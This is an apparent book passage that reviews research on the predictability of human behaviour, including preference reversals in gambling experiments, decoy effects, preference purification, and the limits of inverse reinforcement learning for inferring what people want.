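The contest to predict school grades described earlier was part of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict what would happen to families years later, a harder task than predicting survey answers. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or joined a training programme. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the rest and based the final scores on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

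The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0 means an entry did no better than predicting the average. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many entries. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

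As with the grades, a model can score this low without being wrong. Suppose the true chance of some misfortune is 15 percent for a quarter of families and 3 percent for the others, so that 6 percent suffer it overall. A model that gives every family exactly the right chance would score 0.05, even though it correctly identifies the families whose risk is five times that of the rest.

The choice of method was probably not the main limit on accuracy. The teams used very different techniques, but even the two most different sets of predictions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The predictions may have shared some errors because the models were all trained on the same small sample. The data also lacked genetic and geographic information, which the organisers left out for privacy reasons. Some of the error came from events in people's lives, such as Charles's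 move to the basement.

### Laws of behaviour and reasons for action

Some philosophers have argued that no complete model of a person is possible, whatever anyone measures. Alan Turing answered one such argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The argument starts from the premise that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. According to the argument, a person who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines.

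Turing pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, because there may be machines that don't operate by rules of this kind. He also distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which the argument conflates. Rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", are instructions that people can follow knowingly. Laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", are laws of nature applied to a human body. Even if it is obvious that no complete set of rules of conduct exists, the same is not obvious for laws of behaviour. People could look for such laws only by observation, and no amount of searching would entitle them to conclude that there are none.

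Turing's last example is a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number nobody had tried. The program itself is a well-specified model of the machine and takes up very little storage, but it is hard to infer from the machine's behaviour. So even if a compact and exact model of a person exists, it may be impossible to learn it from what the person does.

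Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI research, objected that Turing conflated two kinds of law in his reply. The body may obey the laws of physics even if no exact laws describe how a person responds to a situation as that person understands it.

A similar gap is central to Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970). Davidson began with three claims that seem to conflict: mental and physical events cause one another, as when a decision moves an arm; wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them; and there are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events. He reconciled them by concluding that each mental event that interacts with the physical world is a physical event. On this view, which he called anomalous monism, a decision to buy a cold drink is also an event in the brain, and strict laws apply to it under a physical description that does not mention decisions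 or drinks.

The third claim rests on how people attribute beliefs and desires. If a man opens an umbrella on a dry day, an observer might decide that he believes it is raining, that he wants shade, or that he is testing the umbrella. The observer chooses the explanation that best fits everything else the man says and does. A strict law linking a brain state to the belief that it is raining would determine whether he had that belief, regardless of what else he said or did. Davidson thought such a law would leave out the standard of overall coherence that makes something a belief.

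G. E. M. Anscombe, among others, denied that causes always fall under strict laws, and without that premise Davidson has no proof that mental events are physical. Jaegwon Kim argued that if events have their effects only because of their physical properties, an event's being a desire makes no difference to what happens. Davidson replied that events have effects however anyone describes them, but this does not seem to explain why the mental description matters. Another objection is that geologists and biologists also lack strict laws and still make good predictions. That seems right, and it limits what follows from Davidson's argument, since he accepted rough generalisations about what people think and do.

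Neither argument rules out a well-specified model of recorded behaviour. The traffic-light argument, even if it were sound, would rule out only a complete book of instructions for living. Davidson's would rule out exact laws connecting brain states or circumstances to beliefs and desires. A table that gives tea a probability of 0.7 is not such a law, because it is meant only to describe one person's morning choices over one period. But if Davidson is right, someone with a perfect physical model of a person's brain would still have to interpret that person to say what they believe or want.

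### Telling people the prediction

Announcing a prediction may change the outcome it predicts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that a correct public prediction is sometimes still possible.

Suppose that a person who is told they will act with probability q then acts with probability f(q). The announcement is correct if f(q) = q. If f is continuous (has no jumps), at least one announcement is correct. The difference f(q) − q is zero or more when q is 0, and zero or less when q is 1, so it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1. For a mildly contrary person with f(q) = 1 − q, announcing 0.8 makes the true probability 0.2, but announcing 0.5 is correct.

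The result does not provide a method for finding that number. If the forecaster announces 0.8, the person may act only 20 percent of the time. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 0.2, the person will act 80 percent of the time, and the forecasts can alternate forever. There may also be several correct announcements. If people like to do what is expected of them, with f(q) = 3q² − 2q³, then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. The forecaster can choose which one comes true, and even perfectly accurate forecasts would not show what the person would have done without them.

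No announced probability q is correct for someone who acts exactly when q is below 0.5. Announcing 0.4 makes the act certain, and announcing 0.6 prevents it. A real person would probably waver when q was close to 0.5. If the chance of acting falls smoothly as q rises, however steeply, some announcement near 0.5 is correct, but it doesn't help predict whether the person will act. Simon's elections are an easier case, because the sharp reactions of thousands of voters can add up to a nearly smooth curve.

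A model can be well-specified even for a perfect contrarian. The announcement is another feature of the situation, and the model "acts if and only if the announced probability is below 0.5" predicts this person without error. A friend who reads the prediction in private will always find it right. The contrarian does rule out a forecaster who has to tell the person the answer and still be correct.

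### Has a changing person one process to match?

A model with fixed parameters also assumes that the process stays the same while the data are collected. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues answered about one question in five differently after two weeks. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have answered carelessly or never had a settled view. The agreement rate does not distinguish between these explanations.

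Slow change puts a limit on what anyone can learn by keeping records. Suppose that a person's chance of choosing tea in the morning falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over 400 days. A researcher who estimates the current chance from the last n mornings gets a noisy figure if n is small and an outdated one if n is large. The expected squared error is roughly

$$(0.0005\,n)^2 + \frac{0.25}{n},$$

which is smallest when n is about 80. The estimate is then typically off by 7 percentage points, and older records only make it worse. A researcher who knew that the decline was steady could do better, but would be relying on an assumption about how people change.

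In principle, a model can account for changes in a person by including everything that has happened to them so far in its features. There may well be one fixed rule that turns these histories into actions. But no history occurs twice, so each row in the lookup table for a single life would have one observation, and a model that gave probability 1 to whatever the person did would fit perfectly. Predicting what the person will do tomorrow therefore requires an assumption about how tomorrow resembles earlier days or other people's lives.

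Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. In *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976), Davidson recalled an experiment in which he and a colleague had people choose repeatedly between the same few options. Their choices became more consistent from one session to the next, although nobody rewarded them for consistency or told them how they were doing. Davidson concluded that no theory that assumed fixed preferences could have predicted their choices accurately, even under carefully controlled conditions.

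## Preference reversals: when the answer depends on how the question is put

In the experiment Davidson recalled, people's choices changed as they answered the same kind of question again and again. Answers can also conflict when a researcher asks about the same thing in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

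| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

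Across six pairs, the students chose the safer bet 51 percent of the time. In 83 percent of those cases, they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6 percent of the time. The students also rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Choices of the safer bet averaged 3.1 whether or not the students later priced the long shot higher, so they were not merely indifferent between the bets.

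Fewer people reversed in another group, who named the most they would pay for a bet. The figures for this group were 51 percent and 27 percent. Students selling a long shot had asked for an average of $3.56 more than its expected value, but buyers offered about 4 cents below it.

The third experiment used real money and 14 students, each briefed individually and at length. They named selling prices under a procedure meant to reward honesty. A roulette wheel produced a random offer for the bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise the student played it. Naming too high a price may therefore mean missing an offer they would have liked, and naming too low a price may mean selling for less than the bet is worth to them. The students made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded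 them of their earlier answers before the last round. They still reversed in 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet, compared with 11 percent in the other direction.

### A table at the Four Queens

People might take more care in a place where they gamble with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore set up a computer, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Forty-four people finished at least one full game, which took one to four hours. They included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven people who worked as dealers.

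The players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet 10 percent of the time.

The casino game also included bets with a negative expected value, which players would normally pay to avoid. These bets help to rule out the explanation that people ask high prices because they hope to drive a bargain or want to keep the bet and play it. If that were the reason, reversals would be less likely with bad bets. But in 76 percent of the cases where players chose the bet with the larger, less likely loss, they later offered more to get rid of that bet than the other one.

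Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win, then reducing it by too little to account for the odds and the possible loss. For a bad bet, they would start from the amount they could lose. When choosing between two bets, people have no such obvious starting point and can compare the odds directly.

Their experiment with buying prices supports this account. It used 49 pairs of bets with varying possible wins and losses. When the long shot had a larger possible loss than the safer bet, more people chose the safer bet, but the difference in losses did not affect the prices. When the long shot had a much larger prize, more people put a higher price on it, but the size of the prize did not affect the choices.

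### No single number gives both answers

Suppose that every bet has a utility U for a given person, and that more money is always better. If the person chooses the safer bet S over the long shot L, then

$$U(S) > U(L).$$

A bet's selling price has the same utility as the bet, so if the price of L is higher than the price of S, then

$$U(L) = u(\text{price of } L) > u(\text{price of } S) = U(S),$$

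which contradicts the choice. The argument makes no assumption about how people combine prizes and probabilities, so it applies to prospect theory as well as expected utility. Changing the exponent or the decision weights cannot help. (Buying prices are a partial exception, because paying for a bet changes what its owner can end up with. Expected utility allows some reversals there, although people reversed less often with buying prices than with selling prices, for which it allows none.)

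The inconsistency could cost people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic released part of an interview with a student who had three times chosen a safer bet, with a maximum prize of 400 points, over a long shot with a prize of 1,600. He finally priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. If he stood by all his answers, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and then buy that from him for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the exchange could start again.

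In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how their reversals could lose them points. Two refused to change anything.

### Attempts to explain the reversals away

Perhaps people have one preference and sometimes report it wrongly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose the safer bet is truly better in a share p of cases, and that choices and prices each give the wrong order at some fixed rate. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet and d the share in which both favour the long shot. Let b be the share in which people choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. The error rates then cancel out,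 leaving

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

In the first experiment the right-hand side is 0.29. No value of p can produce this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments also give figures above 0.25.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw the finding as a threat to the theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that, taken at face value, it suggested that no optimisation of any sort lay behind even the simplest choices. They designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, and considered weak incentives, confusion and even participants' distrust of psychologists as experimenters as possible explanations. The reversals persisted under stricter controls and with real money at stake.

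Some economists then questioned the pricing procedure. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that if people violate expected utility in certain ways, the random-offer procedure no longer gives them a reason to state their true price. A person with a single consistent preference could then appear to reverse it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because students also reversed their preferences in the first experiment, which had no real offers.

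Repeated trading may reduce the problem. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox with making reversals less common. They attribute reversals to how the question is asked, combined with randomness in people's choices. But if reversals fall after repetition, practice may have helped people express a preference they had all along, or it may have taught them to give consistent answers.

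### Noise and circular preferences

A more careful treatment of noise is needed before ruling it out, because random choices can produce a lopsided pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give the example of somebody who is equally likely to choose either bet. Offered a certain sum of cash, this person prefers the long shot to the cash 27 percent of the time and the safer bet to the cash 7 percent of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance of choosing the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet and the safer bet over the long shot is

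$$0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5 \approx 0.13.$$

The chance of going round the circle the other way is only about 0.03. In the example, the person would choose a particular smaller sum of cash exactly half the time against either bet, so the bets are equally good by that measure. A researcher who saw the circular choices might still think that the person had truly circular preferences.

To get round this, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum at which each person was equally likely to take the cash or the bet. Their second experiment had 184 participants at the University of Warwick. The safer bet gave an 80 percent chance of £12 and the long shot gave a 25 percent chance of £50. Losing either bet paid nothing. Participants chose four times between each bet and each of eight sums from £4 to £11, and eight times between the two bets. They also stated a value for each bet four times with a slider,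 under the random-offer procedure. The instructions avoided words such as "price" and "sell".

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices between a bet and cash, only 13 of the 184 people had values that contradicted their usual choice between the two bets, 12 of them in the familiar direction. With values from the slider, 117 people reversed in the familiar direction and one in the other. Among those 117, 85 chose the safer bet all eight times even though they valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

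Most of the effect comes from asking people to state a value. Values inferred from choices produced about a tenth as many reversals as stated values, but the numbers should have been similar if circular preferences were the main cause. On average, participants valued the safer bet at £8.18 in their choices and £8.87 on the slider. They valued the long shot at £6.55 in their choices and £18.32 on the slider.

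### Modelling the answers without a preference

A researcher can still model this behaviour by treating the way of asking as another feature in the record, like the starting side of a coin. For the favourable bets in the casino, three probabilities exactly reproduce how often each combination of answers occurred: 0.47 for choosing the safer bet, 0.81 for putting a higher price on the long shot among players who chose the safer bet, and 0.90 for doing so among players who chose the long shot. A model for new players or different odds would need much more data, but the reversals don't rule one out.

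The two probabilities for prices, 0.81 and 0.90, are also close, so knowing which bet a player chose hardly helped predict which one the player would price higher.

Loomes and Pogrebna found something similar when they ranked people by how highly they valued each bet. For the long shot, the rankings from choices and from the slider had a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. But the slider rankings for two different long shots had a correlation of 0.92. People were therefore not answering at random, though a researcher could learn little from their slider answers about what they would choose.

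A model that gives each bet one value for choices and another for prices can therefore be well-specified, or close to it, when no model with a single utility per bet can be. But if a researcher wants to know which bet is better for someone, the model gives no reason to use one value rather than the other. It also doesn't prove that the person has no single true preference, since they might have one and misreport it when naming prices.

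### A decoy that helps its rival

Pricing is an unfamiliar task, so an economist might decide to study only choices and allow for noise. The usual way to do this is a random-utility model, in which each option's utility varies between people or occasions and people choose whichever option has the highest utility at the time. If A is the set of options on offer,

$$P(x \mid A) = \Pr(U_x \ge U_y \text{ for every } y \text{ in } A).$$

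The model can have any distribution of utilities, as long as the distribution does not depend on what else is on offer. But it makes one prediction that no choice of distribution can change. If x has the highest utility out of three options, it also has the highest utility when one of the other two is removed. So adding an option z can take choices away from x but never give it more:

$$P(x \mid A \cup \{z\}) \le P(x \mid A).$$

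Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported violations of this rule in 1982. They added a decoy to a pair of options. The decoy was clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other, and adding it made the option that beat it more popular. In a later experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36 percent took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2 percent chose it, but the share who took the Cross pen rose to 46 percent.

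Each group had just over 100 people, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of six to seven points and is weak evidence by itself. The broader evidence is mixed. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that decoys often worked when options were described by numbers, such as a price and a quality score, but usually failed when people saw pictures or tried the products. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy should work only if people notice that it is worse than one option and do not already have a strong preference. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues, however, found a decoy effect when people judged which of several rectangles was the largest.

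Random-utility models seem to be wrong about some sets of options, but this seems to matter less for many ordinary purchases than the early experiments suggested. A single real violation shows that the whole class of models is misspecified for the choices involved. A researcher can repair the model by letting an option's utility depend on the other options, as in the neural networks that took both lotteries as input together, but then the option no longer has a utility independent of the alternatives.

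Someone with a stable preference can still commit a real violation. In an example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, and the diner switches to steak. He preferred a good steak to salmon all along, and he takes the extra dishes as a sign that the cook can be trusted with one. People might likewise infer something about the quality of the Cross pen from the inferior pen. This explanation is much less plausible for the rectangles, since people could see everything they needed to judge them.

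### Preferences made on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no preference until somebody asks, and that they build one while answering, with a method that depends on the question. Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says they are nothing until he calls them, which is how Slovic saw many preferences.

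Some of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed described their answers in much the same way. One had chosen the bet that was more likely to win him points, but said he assessed the long shot differently when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". Another said he used one model for choosing and another for pricing, that neither was really accurate, and that he would not change them.

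On this view, neither the choice nor the price can stand in for a true value. In work on surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory argued that researchers should act as architects who help people build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who try to uncover one. For the pair of bets, a researcher might go through the odds and prizes with somebody and point out any conflict before asking for a final answer.

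Nine of the 11 students interviewed changed at least one answer, but the experimenter pressed them harder the longer they resisted. A student could make their answers consistent either by choosing the long shot or by lowering the price they had put on it, and a different interviewer might have led the same student to the opposite ranking. If the student had no preference beforehand, neither ranking is a mistake.

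The claim has limits. Participants in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments generally took the cash more often as the sum rose, and chose a bet more often as its chance of winning rose. Nearly everyone prefers £10 to £5 however a researcher asks. People are more likely to construct an answer when they have to weigh unlike things, such as a better chance against a bigger prize.

### Removing the errors

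Many behavioural economists take the opposite view and assume that people have consistent preferences but make mistakes when acting on them. They try to remove the mistakes and use the corrected preferences as a proxy for true values. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification in their critique of the approach, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

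This works well when it is clear what went wrong. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. The experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, much less than half, and he admitted he had not been thinking about the odds. An adviser has good reason to ignore that price.

The mistake in Loomes and Pogrebna's pair is harder to identify. If people overprice the long shot because they start from £50 and don't come down far enough, their choices are the better guide and the safer bet should rank higher. But the expected values are £9.60 for the safer bet and £12.50 for the long shot. An economist who thinks such caution about small sums is a mistake could say that the error is in the choices and that the long shot should rank higher.

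Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a more systematic method in 2001. In effect, the researcher fits prospect theory to the answers, treats features such as the decision weights as errors, and combines the remaining utility function with the real probabilities. With the Zurich exponent of 0.8, the safer bet is worth slightly more, at £9.08 against £8.84 for the long shot. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 0.815. With an exponent of 1, the values are the expected values, and the long shot is worth much more.

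The two imaginary people with exponents of 0.8 and 1 named almost the same prices for lotteries with one prize, but someone using purification would recommend the safer bet to the first and the long shot to the second.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, without any evidence that the inner agent exists. Someone could understand the odds perfectly and still find a £50 prize more attractive when considering it alone than when comparing it with an 80 percent chance of £12. Correct reasoning does not require the prize to be equally attractive in both cases.

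Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. He is right about the student who forgot the odds, but his reply does not settle the case of the student who knew he was using two methods and was content with both, because nobody has identified a mistake in that case.

Sugden does without the idea of a true preference. His criterion is that people should have more opportunities to get what they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. He would let people choose, trade or keep the bets as they liked. Economists can use this criterion to judge markets and rules, but it does not help somebody who has to pick one of the bets for someone else.

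### Keeping the choices that do not conflict

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that does not require guessing what people truly want. They say that x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and however the question is put. If the choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other, so the ranking that stands in for the person's true values has gaps.

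We can apply the method to Loomes and Pogrebna's averages by treating them as one person's valuations. The long shot was worth £6.55 in choices and £18.32 on the slider. Both values are between £5 and £20, so the method ranks the long shot above £5 and below £20. It does not rank the long shot against £10, which lies between the two values.

Whether either of the two bets is better depends on what counts as a choice between them. In a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, participants sometimes had to play whichever bet they had priced higher, which made pricing another way of choosing. Someone who picked the safer bet directly but priced the long shot higher had chosen each over the other, so neither is better.

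Under the random-offer procedure, each price reflects only a comparison between one bet and money. The student valued the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. If he would stand by what those prices imply about 475 points, he prefers the long shot to 475 points, 475 points to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. No two of these preferences contradict each other, but the three together form a cycle.

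Bernheim and Rangel's definition breaks the circle if he also chooses from all three options at once, because whichever he picks, he rejects one that was supposed to be better. If he picks the safer bet, 475 points no longer counts as better than it, but the safer bet can still rank above the long shot. If he picks the long shot, the safer bet no longer ranks above it. Whether the safer bet counts as better for him therefore depends partly on a three-way choice that he never faced.

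The gaps grow as researchers find more ways of asking that change people's answers. Bernheim and Rangel let researchers fill some of them by discarding choices people made while misunderstanding their options. That would rule out the price given by the student who forgot the odds. For the other students, a researcher would first have to decide whether the choice or the price was the mistake, and couldn't tell which from the answers alone.

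## The procrastinating writer: inferring what someone wants from what they do

Researchers can ask people to price a bet, but much of what people want is visible only in what they do over weeks or years. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer what people want from such actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and a machine learns to act to get a high total score. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally set out the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the actions. Russell and others have since proposed this as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

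The data are a list of states s and actions a. For a driver, the state includes the car's position and speed, and the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. A Bayesian starts with a prior over reward functions R and updates it on each action:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The last factor is the behavioural model, which gives the chance that someone who wants R will take action a in state s. If it assumed that people always took the best action, one slip by the driver would rule out the true reward function. Most researchers therefore allow for mistakes, often with the Boltzmann rule,

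$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the total future reward someone can expect from taking action a and then acting perfectly. The number β controls how strongly people favour the better action. If one of two actions is better by 1, people take it 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. The kiosk owner used this rule, with β equal to 1, to turn shares of cold drinks into utilities.

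Even listing someone's actions requires judgement. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots in which somebody attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Philosophers could argue about whether hitting back reveals anything about his values. A program that counts it as an ordinary action assumes that it does, and the video can't be used to check that assumption because it doesn't show what went on in his mind.

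### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day she delayed. After the ninth day she can no longer earn the reward. The researcher knows how much working lowers her utility and how large the penalty is, and wants to infer R, which measures how much Alice cares about the paper.

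A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because she gains nothing by waiting. The real Alice waits eight days and writes it on the ninth. Most people will recognise this behaviour, and few would conclude that she doesn't care about the paper.

Hyperbolic discounting is one explanation. Someone who discounts hyperbolically treats an amount A that is D days away as if it were worth

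$$\frac{A}{1+kD}.$$

Suppose that k is 1, the reward arrives on day 10, and each day of delay reduces it by 0.1. A month before day 1, Alice considers moving the work from day 1 to day 2. This would lower the felt effort by 0.001 and the felt reward by 0.0025, so she plans to start on day 1. On day 1, the same postponement lowers the felt effort by 0.5 and the felt reward by only 0.01, so she waits. She keeps waiting for the same reason until day 9, when another delay would lose her the whole reward.

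Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies an amount by a fixed factor for each day of delay. This cannot produce the change of mind, because it shrinks both sides of the comparison in the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

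Steinhardt and Evans applied two behavioural models to Alice. The first assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to R being too small to make the paper worth the work.

Such confidence comes from the Boltzmann rule. If Alice wants the paper written, she loses almost nothing by waiting a day, because she can work tomorrow. The rule therefore gives her a roughly even chance of working each day, and about a 1 in 64 chance of waiting six days in a row. Somebody who thinks the paper isn't worth the effort would wait on most days. Six days of waiting therefore look like strong evidence that Alice doesn't care about the paper, even though a procrastinator who does care would also wait.

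When Alice finally wrote the paper, the first model's estimate of R returned to about where it had started, because the model now attributed all nine days of her behaviour to a high level of noise. The second model, which allowed Alice to be either noisily optimal or a hyperbolic discounter, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. It was right to leave the question open, since six days of waiting don't show whether she cares.

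### Ninety-nine boring days

Alice's behaviour eventually shows that the model is wrong, since somebody who finishes on the last possible day doesn't look indifferent. The error is harder to catch in Steinhardt and Evans's next example, where someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 percent of the days.

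A program that identified the goal and made no mistakes would score 100 percent, but a small mistake could put its score below the other program's. If it identified the goal correctly but wrongly predicted a rest every tenth day before day 100, it would get nine days wrong and score 91 percent. Anyone choosing between the two programs by accuracy would then pick the other one, which is completely wrong about what the person wants. That program's error would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person would carry on with the boring task.

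One might reply that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Students who want to pass an exam revise the topics they expect to come up, while people who read for enjoyment do not. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but the history of language modelling makes them cautious. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet programs that built such trees were worse at predicting the next word than simpler ones that looked only at the preceding words. Getting the structure right helped in too few cases to make up for errors elsewhere. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that seem most closely tied to the reward, although someone would first have to decide which ones those are.

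The records are also poorly suited to inferring long-term plans. Internet companies have short snapshots of very many people, and even their longer records cover mostly what people do online. A company might see a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed, so its data would include the boring work but not the reward.

### When every action is predictable

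Suppose all these problems went away, and a researcher knew exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this knowledge would still not reveal what she wants.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R says what the person wants, and the planner p turns wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour π is what comes out:

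$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The researcher knows π and wants R, but many pairs of p and R give the same π. Alice's nine days have at least these explanations:

| Account of Alice | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastinator | A finished paper | Gives too much weight to today's effort |
| Fully rational | To wait eight days and work on the ninth | Always does what she wants most |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid doing exactly that | Always does what she wants least |
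| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed schedule |

All four predict every action correctly, and the last three can do so for any behaviour. The rational version assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Alice actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version reverses both those rewards and the planner, so the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both in the first row gives an Alice who wants the paper unfinished but plans in a backwards way that gets it written.

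To help Alice, an assistant would need to know which account was right. It should encourage her to start early if she is procrastinating, leave her alone if she is rational, and stop her from doing what she is about to do if she is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour would make it fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

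Some ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best, so it doesn't matter that we can't tell these versions apart from behaviour. Researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if they don't know how rational the person is, more environments don't help, because π already specifies what the person does in all of them.

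Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The last three accounts in the table are hardly any longer, since each consists of the behaviour itself and a few short instructions. Simplicity therefore does nothing to rule them out. It also cannot separate a realistic account from its exact opposite, since turning one into the other takes two minus signs. (These results assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could rig a language so that the right answer was a single character.)

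Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is probably longer than the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic account has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separated people's true valuations from this bias would have to specify both the effect and how it varies between goods. The strange accounts need no such details, because nothing counts as a mistake in them.

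Nobody believes that Alice is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and their theorem implies that such assumptions cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

### Bob's cigarettes

The normative assumptions in Alice's case are so widely shared that the theorem can seem contrived. People do disagree about those in Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, who has smoked for years and would continue even if a completely effective treatment for the habit existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again whatever happened.

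A program that infers that Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour well, even in many situations that have never arisen, which is the standard Steinhardt proposed for misspecified models. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think an AI system assisting Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. In their view, his smoking across many imagined situations does not show that he values it.

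One commenter on their post thought this was confused, saying that Bob does prefer to smoke and merely believes he would prefer not to. The two sides disagree about whether Bob's habits or his considered opinion should count as his preference. More data on his smoking would not settle this, because both sides expect him to keep buying cigarettes.

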